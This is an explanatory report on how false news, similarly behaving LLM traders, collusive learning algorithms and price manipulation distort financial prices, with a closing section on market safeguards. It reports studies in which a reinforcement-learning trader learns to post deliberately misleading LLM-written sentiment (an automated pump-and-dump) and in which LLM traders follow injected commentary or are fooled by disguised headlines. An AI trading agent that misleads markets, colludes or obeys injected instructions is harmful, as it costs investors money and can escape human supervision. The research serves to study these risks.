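At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that there had been explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. The Dow fell by about 145 points, or 1%, in about three minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. The Associated Press and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

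Some trading firms already had programs that scanned the news for words such as "explosion", and many commentators blamed these programs for the selling. That is plausible, but people could also have read the twelve-word tweet and sold within a minute. People wrote the false report, with no known help from AI. Many of the sellers, human or program, relied on the same tweet, so their errors were almost perfectly correlated and they counted as little more than one independent participant, however many there were.

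An image of black smoke rising beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter on the morning of 22 May 2023. One of the accounts that shared it posed as a Bloomberg news feed and had a paid verification badge. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% at most and recovered within minutes, and the local fire department said there had been no explosion. The image was probably AI-generated, since parts of the building and the fence merged unnaturally. This is the only one of the four cases in which AI seems to have made the false item, and it had the smallest price move. The S&P 500 often moves by that much in a morning for no obvious reason, but the timing suggests that the image caused the dip. The timing is only weak evidence that any particular trader, human or automated, believed the image.

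The largest move came on 7 April 2025, after new American tariffs had caused several days of heavy losses. Shortly after 10 a.m., accounts on X, formerly Twitter, posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China, and attributed this to his economic adviser Kevin Hassett. An interviewer had asked Hassett about such a pause that morning, but he had said only that the president would decide. The business channel CNBC repeated the claim on air. The S&P 500 went from a loss of as much as 4.7% earlier that day to a gain of 3.4%. It fell back after the White House called the report fake news, and ended the day down 0.2%.

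The false headline seems to have come from people who misread or misreported the interview, and there is no good evidence that AI wrote it. Programs that read headlines probably bought stocks in response, as did many people who saw it on television. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause, which excluded China, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%. Those who had bought on the false headline and held on made money, even though it had misled them about what the government had decided.

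### Who loses when prices recover quickly

All four price moves reversed within about an hour, and investors who did not trade during that time lost nothing. This is a good reason not to treat the $1 trillion or $136 billion as losses. Both figures come from multiplying a brief price change by every share in existence, and most of those shares did not change hands.

The people who lost money were those who traded at the wrong price, and some had not chosen to trade at that moment. Many small investors leave a stop-loss order with their broker, which sells a share automatically if it falls to a set level. Suppose a share costs $40 and its owner sets the level at $36. In a crash, the price may fall so fast that the share doesn't sell until it reaches $20. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from earlier ones, but this sale would have stood because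 it was only 50% away. The owner would have lost $20 a share to the buyer, even if the price was back near $40 half an hour later.

Brokers and lenders also act on prices at this speed. Someone who has borrowed to buy shares may have to provide more cash when their value falls, and the broker can sell the shares if the cash doesn't arrive. Some funds' programs sell automatically as the market drops, which can push it down further. Managers and bank regulators, by contrast, usually look at prices over days or weeks. A regulator who checked share prices on the morning of 7 May 2010 would have found them almost as informative as if the crash had never happened. For their decisions, the loss that Weller measured is more serious than any of these episodes, because it can last for weeks and no sudden jump draws attention to it.

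How quickly a price recovers also depends on how soon people can find out the truth. Reporters at the White House could see that nothing had exploded, and the fire department could check the Pentagon. When the facts are harder to check or the mispricing is harder to trade against, a price can stay wrong for much longer, as Palm's did for months. Outsiders might be unable to disprove a false report about a company's unpublished accounts until its next earnings announcement.

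## AI traders that make the same mistakes

The news-reading programs of 2013 reacted to single words such as "explosion". An LLM can read a whole article, compare it with a company's accounts and decide how many shares to buy. Whether this makes prices more accurate depends on what the LLMs read and how similarly they respond to it.

### How similarly LLMs trade

Ross and colleagues showed seven LLMs the same 64 market scenarios and recorded how much each model bought or sold. The scenarios differed in how far the price was from the asset's value, which way the price had been moving, how volatile it was and what analysts thought. They ran each model five times in each scenario and averaged the results.

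Sensible traders will all buy an asset that is clearly too cheap, so agreement alone doesn't suggest a shared mistake. The researchers therefore estimated how each model usually responded to mispricing and subtracted that from its trades. If a model usually buys 10 shares when the price is $20 too low but buys 14 in one scenario, something else, such as a rising trend, must explain the other 4. When several models buy more than usual in the same scenarios, their leftover trades are correlated.

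The leftover trades of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010. That implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so even an unlimited number of these models would reduce the variance only about as much as two independent traders. More capable models had more strongly correlated trades, whether the researchers measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning or with people's ratings of chatbot answers. Having the same developer made no significant difference to how correlated two models' trades were.

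The leftover trades may not be mistakes, because a price trend or an analyst's view can contain real information. Weaker models may also have agreed less simply because they traded erratically. Each of the seven models belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could account for much of the pattern.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of LLMs in a prediction market, where traders bet on the answer to a question and the price shows how likely they collectively think each answer is. Ten copies of a small LLM bet on questions with one right and one wrong answer. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy on its own (70.2%), and using 40 copies did not help.

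Much of this correlation came from a late stage of training that teaches models to give answers people prefer. In one model that the researchers tested before and after this stage, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Errors were less correlated between different models (0.40) than between copies of the same model (0.68). This is compatible with Ross and colleagues' finding about companies, because they compared only models that already differed. The questions concerned popular misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike than they would be on other subjects.

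### When shared judgments help and when they hurt

Ross and colleagues also put LLMs into the simulated market described earlier, where the asset's value rises from $100 to $120 and then drops to $90. Each run lasted 100 rounds and used copies of one model from Anthropic or Google. The LLMs received the price, its recent history, their own cash and share balances, and an imperfect estimate of the asset's value. The other participants were noise traders, who bought and sold at random.

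Tracking error fell steadily as LLMs replaced noise traders. When all the traders were LLMs, the error was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A price that stayed at $100 would have an average error of about $10. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models but traded the most cautiously. It traded about 1.15 shares per dollar of mispricing, while Gemini traded 1.51, so Gemini corrected the price faster.

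Unsurprisingly, traders with an estimate of the value beat traders without one. The result still shows that correlated trading can be harmless, or even useful, when the information behind it is good.

The researchers then gave every LLM eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the commentary was vague and conflicting, every order still moved the price towards the true value. In another version, all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and told the LLMs to trade on a lower figure. With this commentary, tracking error rose as LLMs replaced noise traders. In markets with only LLMs, it was five to seven times as high as in markets with only noise traders.

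Suppose the value has just risen to $120 while the price is still $100. An LLM that acts on its own estimate buys. An LLM that adjusts for the commentary's claim that the estimate is 25% too high lowers it to $96 and sells. All the other LLMs have the same commentary, so they sell too, and the price falls when it should rise. Adding more LLMs adds more selling. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini.

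The false discount does not fully explain such large errors. If the LLMs had moved the price exactly to the discounted value, it would have been wrong by about $20 to $31 on average. A price that never moves would be wrong by $10, and noise traders would do no better on average, so the discount alone would make the LLMs' error at most about two to three times the noise traders'. Their error was five to seven times as large, so they must have pushed the price well beyond the value the commentary implied.

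The commentary also included trading instructions, so the experiment partly measured whether the LLMs followed them. False reports in real markets are rarely so explicit, and they seldom reach every trader repeatedly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on LLM traders, describes a less extreme test in which a program wrote fake financial news and revised it according to how a trading agent reacted. About 69% of the fake items influenced the agent's reasoning, but only 26.7% changed its trade.

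The simulated markets also contained no informed people. A trader who had checked the company's accounts could have bought at $96 and profited when the truth came out, and such buying would have pulled the price back up. But people might have believed the commentary too. Because each run used copies of one model, the simulation cannot show whether a mixture of models would have resisted the commentary better.

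### Combining private clues

Prices can also be wrong when all the information is true, if traders fail to work out what the others know. Galanis tested this in 1,772 prediction markets, each with three AI traders. They bet on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million, which depended on whether its sales had met a target in each of three countries. Each trader received private clues about the sales, and the combined clues were always enough to determine the answer.

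In the easiest version, each trader knew the result for one country, and the answer was yes if at least two countries had met the target. The median price of the right answer was almost 1, or near certainty. In a harder version, the answer was yes only if all three countries had met the target, and the median price fell to 0.73.

In the hardest version, each trader knew the results for two countries, and the answer was yes only if exactly two had met the target. In fact all three had, so the right answer was no. The traders could have worked this out as follows:

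1. The first trader knows that B and C met the target but not whether A did, so this trader sets the price of "yes" at 0.50. If B and C had both missed, the first trader would have known that the answer was no and set the price at 0. The others can therefore conclude that at least one of B and C met the target.
2. The second trader knows that A and C met the target but not whether B did, and leaves the price at 0.50. If C had missed, the second trader would have concluded that B had met the target, known all three results, and moved the price to 0 or 1.
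3. The third trader knows that A and B met the target. Because the second trader left the price alone, C must have met it too. The answer is therefore no, and the third trader moves the price to 0.

The third trader has to learn from a price that did not move, by considering what the second trader would have done with different clues. The AI traders mostly failed to do this. The median price of the right answer was 0.5, no better than a coin toss. About 19% of these markets ended with the wrong answer priced as almost certain, compared with about 1% of the easiest ones.

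The hardest version is based on a well-known puzzle in which three girls try to work out the colour of their own hats. The LLMs could describe the puzzle when asked, but none seems to have recognised it in the market. Letting the traders post comments, giving them more rounds, telling them to plan ahead or telling new traders what had worked in earlier markets made no significant difference.

In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the most capable models at the time. These models combined their clues more often in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. In the hardest version, though, more of the failed markets ended near 0.5 instead of at a price that strongly favored the wrong answer. That is better for anyone who relies on the price, because a price of 0.5 is uninformative but not misleading.

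Human traders might have done no better. Galanis did not run the same markets with people, but cites experiments in which most people managed at most two steps of this kind of reasoning. The results therefore show a limit on what AI traders can combine, but not that prices would get worse if AI traders replaced people.

### Bubbles

In laboratory markets, people often bid an asset's price far above its true value before the price collapses. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that LLMs typically kept prices near the true value. Later experiments with more models were less reassuring.

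Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a classic human experiment with 15 LLMs. Six traders forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods and earn more when their forecasts are accurate. The asset pays an average of 3 per period and cash earns 5% interest, so the asset is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60. The current price depends on what the traders expect next:

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

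The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so even a forecast that is much too high looks almost correct. The traders know the payments and the interest rate but not the formula that sets the price.

Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value of 60, for at least three periods. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment had produced one. Four LLMs produced bubbles in every run, and a fifth model did so in 40% of runs. Three others, including Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. The remaining seven produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

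Saxena and colleagues suggest that models of middling ability are the most likely to produce bubbles. These models can project a rising trend but do not work out what the asset is worth. One model, Qwen3-14B, stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers then put six different models into one market. Only two of the six produced bubbles when they traded with copies of themselves, yet about half of the 50 mixed markets had a bubble. In some of these, the price stayed stable for the first 25 periods and then rose sharply.

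The bubbles formed partly because the better models adapted to the others. When Gemini 3 Flash traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it first forecast 60 and earned little. It then switched to predicting what the others would forecast, which made the price swing more widely and earned it 535 points per period against their 388. GPT-5 Mini also began to follow the trend, but more cautiously, so it earned less and made the price steadier. Mixing models reduces correlated error when each judges independently, but may not help when they earn more by predicting one another.

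### Why results on herding differ

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and follow the crowd. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, found that LLMs herded less than people. The study used LLMs to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with finance professionals. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader sees a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and also sees what earlier traders did.

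In the simplest version, traders should always follow their own clue. If an early purchase has raised the price to 70, a trader whose clue points to 0 has one piece of evidence in each direction, so they should value the asset at 50 and sell. A trader whose clue points to 100 should value it at about 84 and buy.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the LLMs followed their private clues 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The LLMs ignored their clues in favour of the trading history in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. The paper also notes that nobody has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

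Following the crowd can be profitable when the price has responded too little to earlier trades, because those trades contain information that the price does not yet reflect. When Hansen and Lee told the LLMs to maximise profit, the LLMs copied more of these worthwhile trades but still missed most of them. They also copied more trades that lost money.

The LLMs may have behaved similarly in Hansen and Lee's experiment and the false-commentary experiment, even though the results differed. In both, they relied heavily on the information in front of them. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate clue, which kept the traders' decisions different, whereas Ross and colleagues' traders all sold because they relied on the same commentary. Traders can therefore make the same mistake at the same time without copying anyone.

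Whether traders gain from following a crowd also depends on how they are rewarded. In the Federal Reserve experiment, a trader's profit depended on what the asset was really worth, so following a mistaken crowd lost money. Saxena and colleagues rewarded accurate forecasts of the next price, which made it profitable to follow a crowd even when the price was far too high. Real investors face both incentives. The longer they plan to hold a share, the more their return depends on the company's profits rather than on the share's price in the near future.

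The separate clues may be the least realistic part of the Federal Reserve experiment. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a response to Hansen and Lee, Liu objects that almost all the information available to AI is public. Liu also notes that the human results date from before 2009, and suggests that LLMs may herd less merely because finance professionals helped train them not to.

### Advisers that sell at the same time

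Traders can also act together because they follow similar rules for limiting losses. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses equations rather than LLMs to simulate AI advisers that manage money for many clients. Each adviser evaluates 20 stocks, adjusts its client's portfolio and checks the risk every day. Some advisers sell when prices become too volatile, and some halve a client's investments after a loss of more than 15%.

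Kohli assumed that one company's model served 80.5% of clients, the largest chatbot provider's share of use in September 2026. The advisers' opinions were then equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients they had. Dividing the clients among a very large number of providers raised the figure only to 3.5. Kohli took the correlation between models from Ross and colleagues, so these results are not separate evidence that LLMs think alike.

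Surprisingly, relying on fewer models did not make market-wide falls worse. Differences of opinion mostly moved money between stocks, while the risk checks led advisers to sell many stocks at once. When the advisers managed 5% of the market, their trading lowered prices by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods, on top of any fall in underlying value. When they managed 15%, it lowered prices by at least 2.2%. Advisers with the same opinions caused much smaller falls when they reviewed each client only once a month. The selling resembles the flash crash, in which the fund company's algorithm also responded to market conditions regardless of what the contracts were worth.

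The number of models mattered more when one of them received false information. A false pessimistic report that misled the largest provider's model lowered prices by 1.05%. When ten providers had equal shares, the same report lowered prices by 0.19% if it misled one provider's model. If it misled all the models, prices fell by more than 1.2% whatever the providers' shares. Using a variety of models therefore protects against a fault in one model much better than against a false report that misleads all of them.

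Kohli also modelled how the advisers would have affected real share prices in past crises. If they had managed 10% of the market in 2020, they would have deepened that year's 39.7% fall by about 8.6 percentage points. In 2008, they would have made the lowest point slightly less severe, because they would have sold early and started buying back before the market reached it. The 10% share is hypothetical, and the results depend on how many advisers use similar risk rules.

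### How far AI agents trade real money

Robinhood opened its accounts to customers' AI agents in May 2026, but professional firms are more cautious. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of the firms used generative AI but gave it little autonomy. In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that professional traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

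Cryptocurrency traders may adopt agents sooner, since bots already trade on crypto exchanges. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) quotes Alex Svanevik, head of the data company Nansen, who expects trading through agents to be the norm by 2028. Both predictions come from people with a stake in the outcome.

Tests on past prices can make AI traders look better than they are, because an LLM's training data may include what happened next. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which LLM traders' risk-adjusted returns fell by 51% to 62% when they were tested on a period after their training data ended. Still, firms seem to benefit from using AI in some form. Galanis cites research finding that hedge funds using generative AI earned 2% to 4% more a year, after adjusting for risk, than funds that did not.

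LLMs can also affect prices without placing any orders. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. If many of them ask the same chatbot about the same news and follow its advice, their errors can be correlated even though each person decides and trades separately.

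## Trading algorithms that collude or push prices

Traders who know exactly what an asset is worth can still leave its price wrong. They profit from the gap between price and value, and each share they buy narrows it, so as a group they earn most when they all limit their trading. People usually have to talk to one another to arrange this, but Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple learning programs can arrive at it by trial and error. This is tacit collusion, in which competitors who have not communicated or agreed on anything still earn more than competition would allow.

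### The simulated market

The researchers extended Kyle's model to include at least two informed traders. In each round, these traders buy or sell a new asset that expires when the round ends. They learn its true value beforehand but cannot see the noise traders' orders. Another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is below the asset's usual value. The market maker sets a price that keeps both its holdings and its pricing errors small. If many investors ignore news, the market maker mostly tries to keep its holdings small, and each extra share moves the price by about the same amount however the informed traders behave.

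Each informed trader is a separate program that uses Q-learning, a basic kind of reinforcement learning. Its inputs are the value of the current asset and the value and price of the previous one. It chooses among 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly less than a cartel member would trade to slightly more than a competitor would. For every combination of inputs and order size, the program stores an estimate of the profit that will follow, both immediately and later. After each round it updates the estimate for the order it has just placed:

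new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

At first the programs choose orders at random, but during training they gradually switch to choosing the order with the highest estimate. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each market and continued each one until no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. This took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

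The researchers measured collusion by comparing the programs' profits with two benchmarks. In the competitive benchmark, each trader maximises its own profit in the current round, given what the others do. In the cartel benchmark, the traders maximise their joint profit.

collusion score = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

On a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel), the average score was about 0.75 with two programs, little noise and many investors who ignored news. The programs earned about 10% more than they would have under competition.

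### Why smaller orders leave less information in the price

Suppose an asset that is usually worth $100 is worth $130 this time, and each share of net buying raises the price by half a cent. The formulas of Dou and colleagues imply that two competing traders would buy 2,000 shares each, which would raise the price to $120. Two cartel members would buy only 1,500 each. The price would reach $115, and each would earn more because the profit per share would be $15 instead of $10. A collusion score of 0.75 lies between these cases:

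| | Shares each | Price | Profit each | Reader's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2,000 | $120.00 | $20,000 | $7.50 |
| Score of 0.75 | 1,750 | $117.50 | $21,875 | $8.57 |
| Cartel | 1,500 | $115.00 | $22,500 | $10.00 |

The last column assumes that readers know the price moves only part of the way to the asset's value. Someone who sees a cartel's price of $115 can double the $15 rise and conclude that the asset is worth $130. But doubling the rise also doubles the effect of noise. If noise traders typically move the price up or down by $5, the corrected estimate is typically wrong by $10. Under competition the reader multiplies the rise by only 1.5, so the typical error is $7.50.

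Dou and colleagues measure how informative a price is by dividing the variance of informed traders' orders by the variance of noise traders' orders. In the example, this ratio is 23% lower at a score of 0.75 than under competition, and 44% lower in a cartel. In their simulations, prices were also less informative and pricing errors were larger when there was more collusion.

A cartel moves the price halfway to the true value, as the single informed trader does in Kyle's model. Even perfect collusion therefore loses only the information that competition would have added to the price. If AI allowed many more firms to become informed, prices could still improve overall. Collusion generally weakened as the researchers raised the number of programs from two to nine.

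### Collusion through punishment

A cartel member can always earn more in the current round by defecting. In the example, a trader who buys 2,000 shares while the other buys 1,500 raises the price to $117.50 and earns $25,000, which is $2,500 more than if it had also bought 1,500. The other trader earns only $18,750. But if both then compete for two similar rounds, each earns $2,500 less per round than if both had kept to 1,500 shares, so the defector loses more than it gained.

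The programs cannot see each other's orders, but an unusually large price move suggests that somebody traded too much. To test whether the programs responded to such moves, the researchers added an unexpected noise order after training. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual trade did not change what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led both programs to trade more heavily in the next round, by about the same amount in each case. The reaction was much weaker a round later. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the collusion score fell to zero.

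The programs do not reason about punishment, and their behaviour develops in stages:

1. While orders are still random, large orders earn the most, so both programs come to favour them.
2. Once both programs regularly place large orders, these orders earn less, and the estimates for them fall.
3. Occasional random choices reveal that small orders do better after a round in which the price moved moderately. Small orders also keep price moves moderate, so the same situation keeps recurring and the programs settle into it.
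4. After a large price move, large orders still have the higher estimate. Both programs therefore trade heavily, which works as a punishment.

Collusion through punishment only works if the price shows how much the informed traders bought. When noise traders' orders are very large, they hide the informed ones, and the programs do not learn to punish. The programs also do not learn to punish when few investors ignore news. The market maker then treats each order as more informative, so informed traders have to trade cautiously to protect their advantage, and the price mostly reflects noise.

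### Collusion through shared timidity

In these markets the programs still earn more than competition would allow, because they share the same flaw in how they learn. Suppose noise traders buy so heavily that the price of the $130 asset rises to $150. A program that bought 2,000 shares loses $40,000, while one that bought 1,500 loses $30,000. After a heavy loss, a program sharply lowers its estimate of that order's profit and stops placing the order, so it never gets the evidence that the loss was bad luck. Good luck distorts the estimates for less time, because the program repeats an order that did well and later results bring the estimate back down.

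Large orders lose the most money, so the programs are most likely to stop placing them. If only one program switched to smaller orders, its rival would benefit. Because they all do, the price moves less and they all earn more. Their shift to smaller orders is a correlated error, even though every program has the asset's true value.

The researchers confirmed the difference by forcing one trained program to trade more heavily for a single round. That program earned more at the other's expense in both kinds of market. In the market with little noise, both programs traded heavily in the next round. In the noisy market, the other program did not react, and the first returned to its smaller orders.

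When many investors ignore news, the collusion score is high at low noise, falls as noise increases, and then rises again as timidity replaces punishment. The 2025 paper reports above-competitive profits at every noise level, although Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes intermediate noise levels as free of collusion. When few investors ignore news, only timidity appears, regardless of noise.

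### Is it collusion, and would it happen in real markets?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the abstract of Dou and colleagues' paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead. In their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and if each could gain in the short run by trading differently, at the others' expense. The word may matter in court, but the price contains less information either way.

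The broader point in Brown's title is partly right. The lone informed trader in Kyle's model also holds back orders, and nobody calls that collusion. Restraint sustained by punishment goes beyond ordinary caution, because each program passes up a profit that it could make now but that would bring heavier competition. Timidity is a less convincing case of collusion, since the programs misestimate what large orders earn. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it may not count as collusion in the terminology of an influential earlier study of pricing algorithms.

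The length of the training is a more serious problem. At one round per second during American trading hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years and 50 billion would take about 8,500. Dou and colleagues reply that firms commonly train such programs in simulated markets before using them to trade. But a firm does not have its rivals' programs to train against. The paper's programs learned together in a market whose rules never changed, so their collusion does not show that programs trained separately would collude when they traded against each other.

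Real trading systems may also be more sophisticated. In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues concede that these systems may not rely only on Q-learning, but argue that firms could have a reason to keep their programs simple. If one firm adopted a better program, the others would have to follow, and the extra profits would disappear. In one of their simulations, the programs could also choose how accurately they learned, and they settled on less accurate learning even though any one of them could have gained by improving alone. This restraint seems unlikely to last in an industry where many firms compete to have the best technology and new ones can enter.

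Goldstein argues that the results should carry over to real markets because programs, unlike human volunteers, have no awareness of being in an experiment. That removes one common worry about laboratory studies, but real markets may still differ from the simulated one in ways that affect the results. Goldstein also says that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot easily look for collusion in actual trades. So far, the evidence shows that learning programs can collude under certain conditions, but not that they have done so in a real financial market.

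### Programs that exploit investors who chase rising prices

Collusion of this kind makes prices move too little. In a second paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied programs that make prices move too far. These programs use a more advanced form of Q-learning that lets them plan for how their trades will affect later prices. Knowledge at Wharton presented the work to a wider audience in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026).

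Some investors in this simulated market buy because the price is rising and sell because it is falling. Goldstein describes how the programs exploit them without communicating with each other. When an asset's value increases, the programs buy together and push the price above the new value. The rise attracts these investors, and the programs sell before the price returns to the true value. The simpler programs from the first paper did not produce this pattern.

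Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $110, but the programs buy and other investors follow them, pushing the price to $118. A program that bought at $108 and sold at $116 would make $8 a share, even though the asset was never worth more than $110. Anyone judging the news by the price would think it nearly twice as good as it was.

Other traders could profit by selling at $118, which would limit the rise. The model includes such traders, but Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes them as constrained. How far prices overshoot in practice would depend on how much money these traders had and whether price-chasing investors kept returning after losing money.

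### Deliberately moving a price

Even a simple program can manipulate a price if other traders mistake its uninformed orders for informed ones. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this in 817 markets on Manifold, a platform where people bet on events such as elections, wars and AI progress. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They placed a bet that raised the estimated probability by 5 percentage points in the first group, placed one that lowered it by 5 points in the second, and did nothing in the third. The bets contained no information about the events.

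The gap between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down was 10 points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and still 5.6 after 60 days. Each push cost at most about $2, because the researchers left out markets that were more expensive to move. In a 1998 study of racetrack betting that they cite for comparison, the effect of large random bets disappeared within about 20 minutes. The bettor in that study cancelled the bets before the race, and bettors may have found it easier to agree on the horses' chances.

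Rasooly and Rozzi explain the lasting effect with a model in which traders disagree, dislike risk and have limited money. In a simulation with 11 such traders, they reversed only about 40% of a push from 50% to 55%, even when they all ignored what the price might reveal. When traders instead adopted the market's probability as their own, the price did not move back at all. Learning from prices usually makes a market better informed, but here it preserves the error.

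After a week, about half the push had disappeared in markets with more trading than usual on the previous day, compared with 19% in the rest. Prices also recovered faster in markets with more traders, and probably in those where the forecasting site Metaculus offered a separate estimate of the same probability. A follow-up experiment in 110 markets used a currency that traders could exchange for dollars. The researchers moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of about $16, and the effect again faded but did not disappear during the six or seven days they could observe.

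In the main experiment, Manifold users could turn their winnings only into donations to charity, and the markets were small, with an average of 27 traders when the researchers placed their bet. The results are therefore weak evidence about shares in a large company, where moving the price as much would cost far more and many professionals would look for the error. They are more worrying for obscure questions on which a prediction market is the only public estimate. An AI agent could cheaply place bets like these in thousands of small markets and repeat them whenever prices recovered.

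### Moving a price with words

A trader can push up a price more cheaply by persuading others to buy than by buying. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) builds a simulated stock market from real Nasdaq order records and puts two automated traders in it. One reads a sample of social media posts about once a minute, uses a language model to classify each as positive, neutral or negative, and trades in the direction of the prevailing mood.

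The other trader uses reinforcement learning. About every 30 seconds, it chooses how many shares to trade and a number between −1 and 1 for the mood of its next post. The software converts this number into a phrase, such as "extremely negative", and an LLM writes a post to match. The trader's only reward is the change in the value of its holdings. Nobody instructs it to mislead anyone, but the mood it chooses doesn't have to match what it expects the price to do.

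Byrd reports that the trader learned to increase its profit by manipulating the mood of its posts. This automates the pump-and-dump scheme, in which someone praises a share they own to sell it at a higher price. Byrd had earlier shown that a learning trader can also discover spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Navinder Sarao admitted to spoofing after the flash crash.

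The experiment makes manipulation easy, since Byrd designed the other trader to treat what it reads as true and gave it no way to learn that a source is unreliable. Real traders can ignore an anonymous account that is always enthusiastic. The result still shows that a program can learn to mislead others when its designer has asked only for profit. A firm that instructs its program not to lie might not prevent this if it rewards the program for profit alone and lets it publish text.

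AI traders can also be manipulated. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which researchers altered headlines on a single day, using hidden text and letters that looked normal to people but were different characters to a computer. This reduced the trading systems' annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average, and by 17.7 in the worst case. In another study, a rival shifted the prices that AI agents set by changing only how market data was presented, not the numbers themselves. A person reading the same screen might notice nothing wrong, so human supervision might not catch such an attack.

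### Bots on prediction markets

Polymarket and Kalshi handle much more money than Manifold. Rasooly and Rozzi put Polymarket's 2024 trading volume at about $7 billion. Both platforms let customers connect programs that trade automatically, so bots do take part, but it is unclear how much of the trading they do or how many use AI.

Polymarket records each account's trades on a public blockchain. An account that trades hundreds of times an hour, day and night, almost certainly belongs to a bot. The record does not show whether that bot uses an LLM or a fixed rule, and one person may control many accounts. Kalshi's public trading data does not identify the traders. Companies that sell trading bots benefit when bots seem common and profitable. Their figures for bots' share of trades or profits are not evidence unless the companies explain how they identified the bots and which accounts they counted.

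There is better evidence that bots are common on Manifold, where Rasooly and Rozzi report that they do a large share of the trading and try to exploit mispricings. Prices there are fairly accurate overall, and events given a 40% chance have happened about 40% of the time. Yet the bots did not fully reverse the effect of the researchers' bets on prices within 60 days. The bots may have made the markets harder to manipulate, but the experiment had no similar markets without bots for comparison.

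## Safeguards for markets

Regulators wrote most of today's market safeguards after crashes and software failures. These rules can stop trading during a sudden fall and limit the damage from a faulty program. They are less suited to learning programs that manipulate prices or to many AI traders making the same mistake. Supervisors spent much of 2026 considering how to address both problems.

### Trading halts and price bands

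Rules known as circuit breakers halt all share trading on American exchanges for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, for another 15 minutes when it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day when it falls 20%. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. The S&P 500 fell by more than 8% during the flash crash, but this did not trigger a halt because the rules at the time required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow. Regulators later tightened the rules.

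Each stock also has a price band. A large company's shares, if priced above $3, cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. A share that has averaged $40 can therefore trade no lower than $38, which rules out one-cent trades like those of 2010. For most smaller companies the limit is 10%. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

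A halt gives people time to check the news and place new orders. Suppose false news drives an index down from 120. A halt triggered by a 7% fall stops it at 111.60, which is 8.40 too low, and traders can discover the mistake before the price falls further. But if the news is true and the index is now worth 90, the same halt leaves the last price 21.60 too high. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% rule stopped trading on four days, and the S&P 500 went on falling until 23 March. Investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, so a rule that held prices up would have made them less informative.

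Halts can also make other prices worse. On 24 August 2015 the price bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. The pauses made this unreliable, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after many investors seem to have rushed to sell before the halt could lock them in.

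### Order limits and off switches

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size suggests an error.

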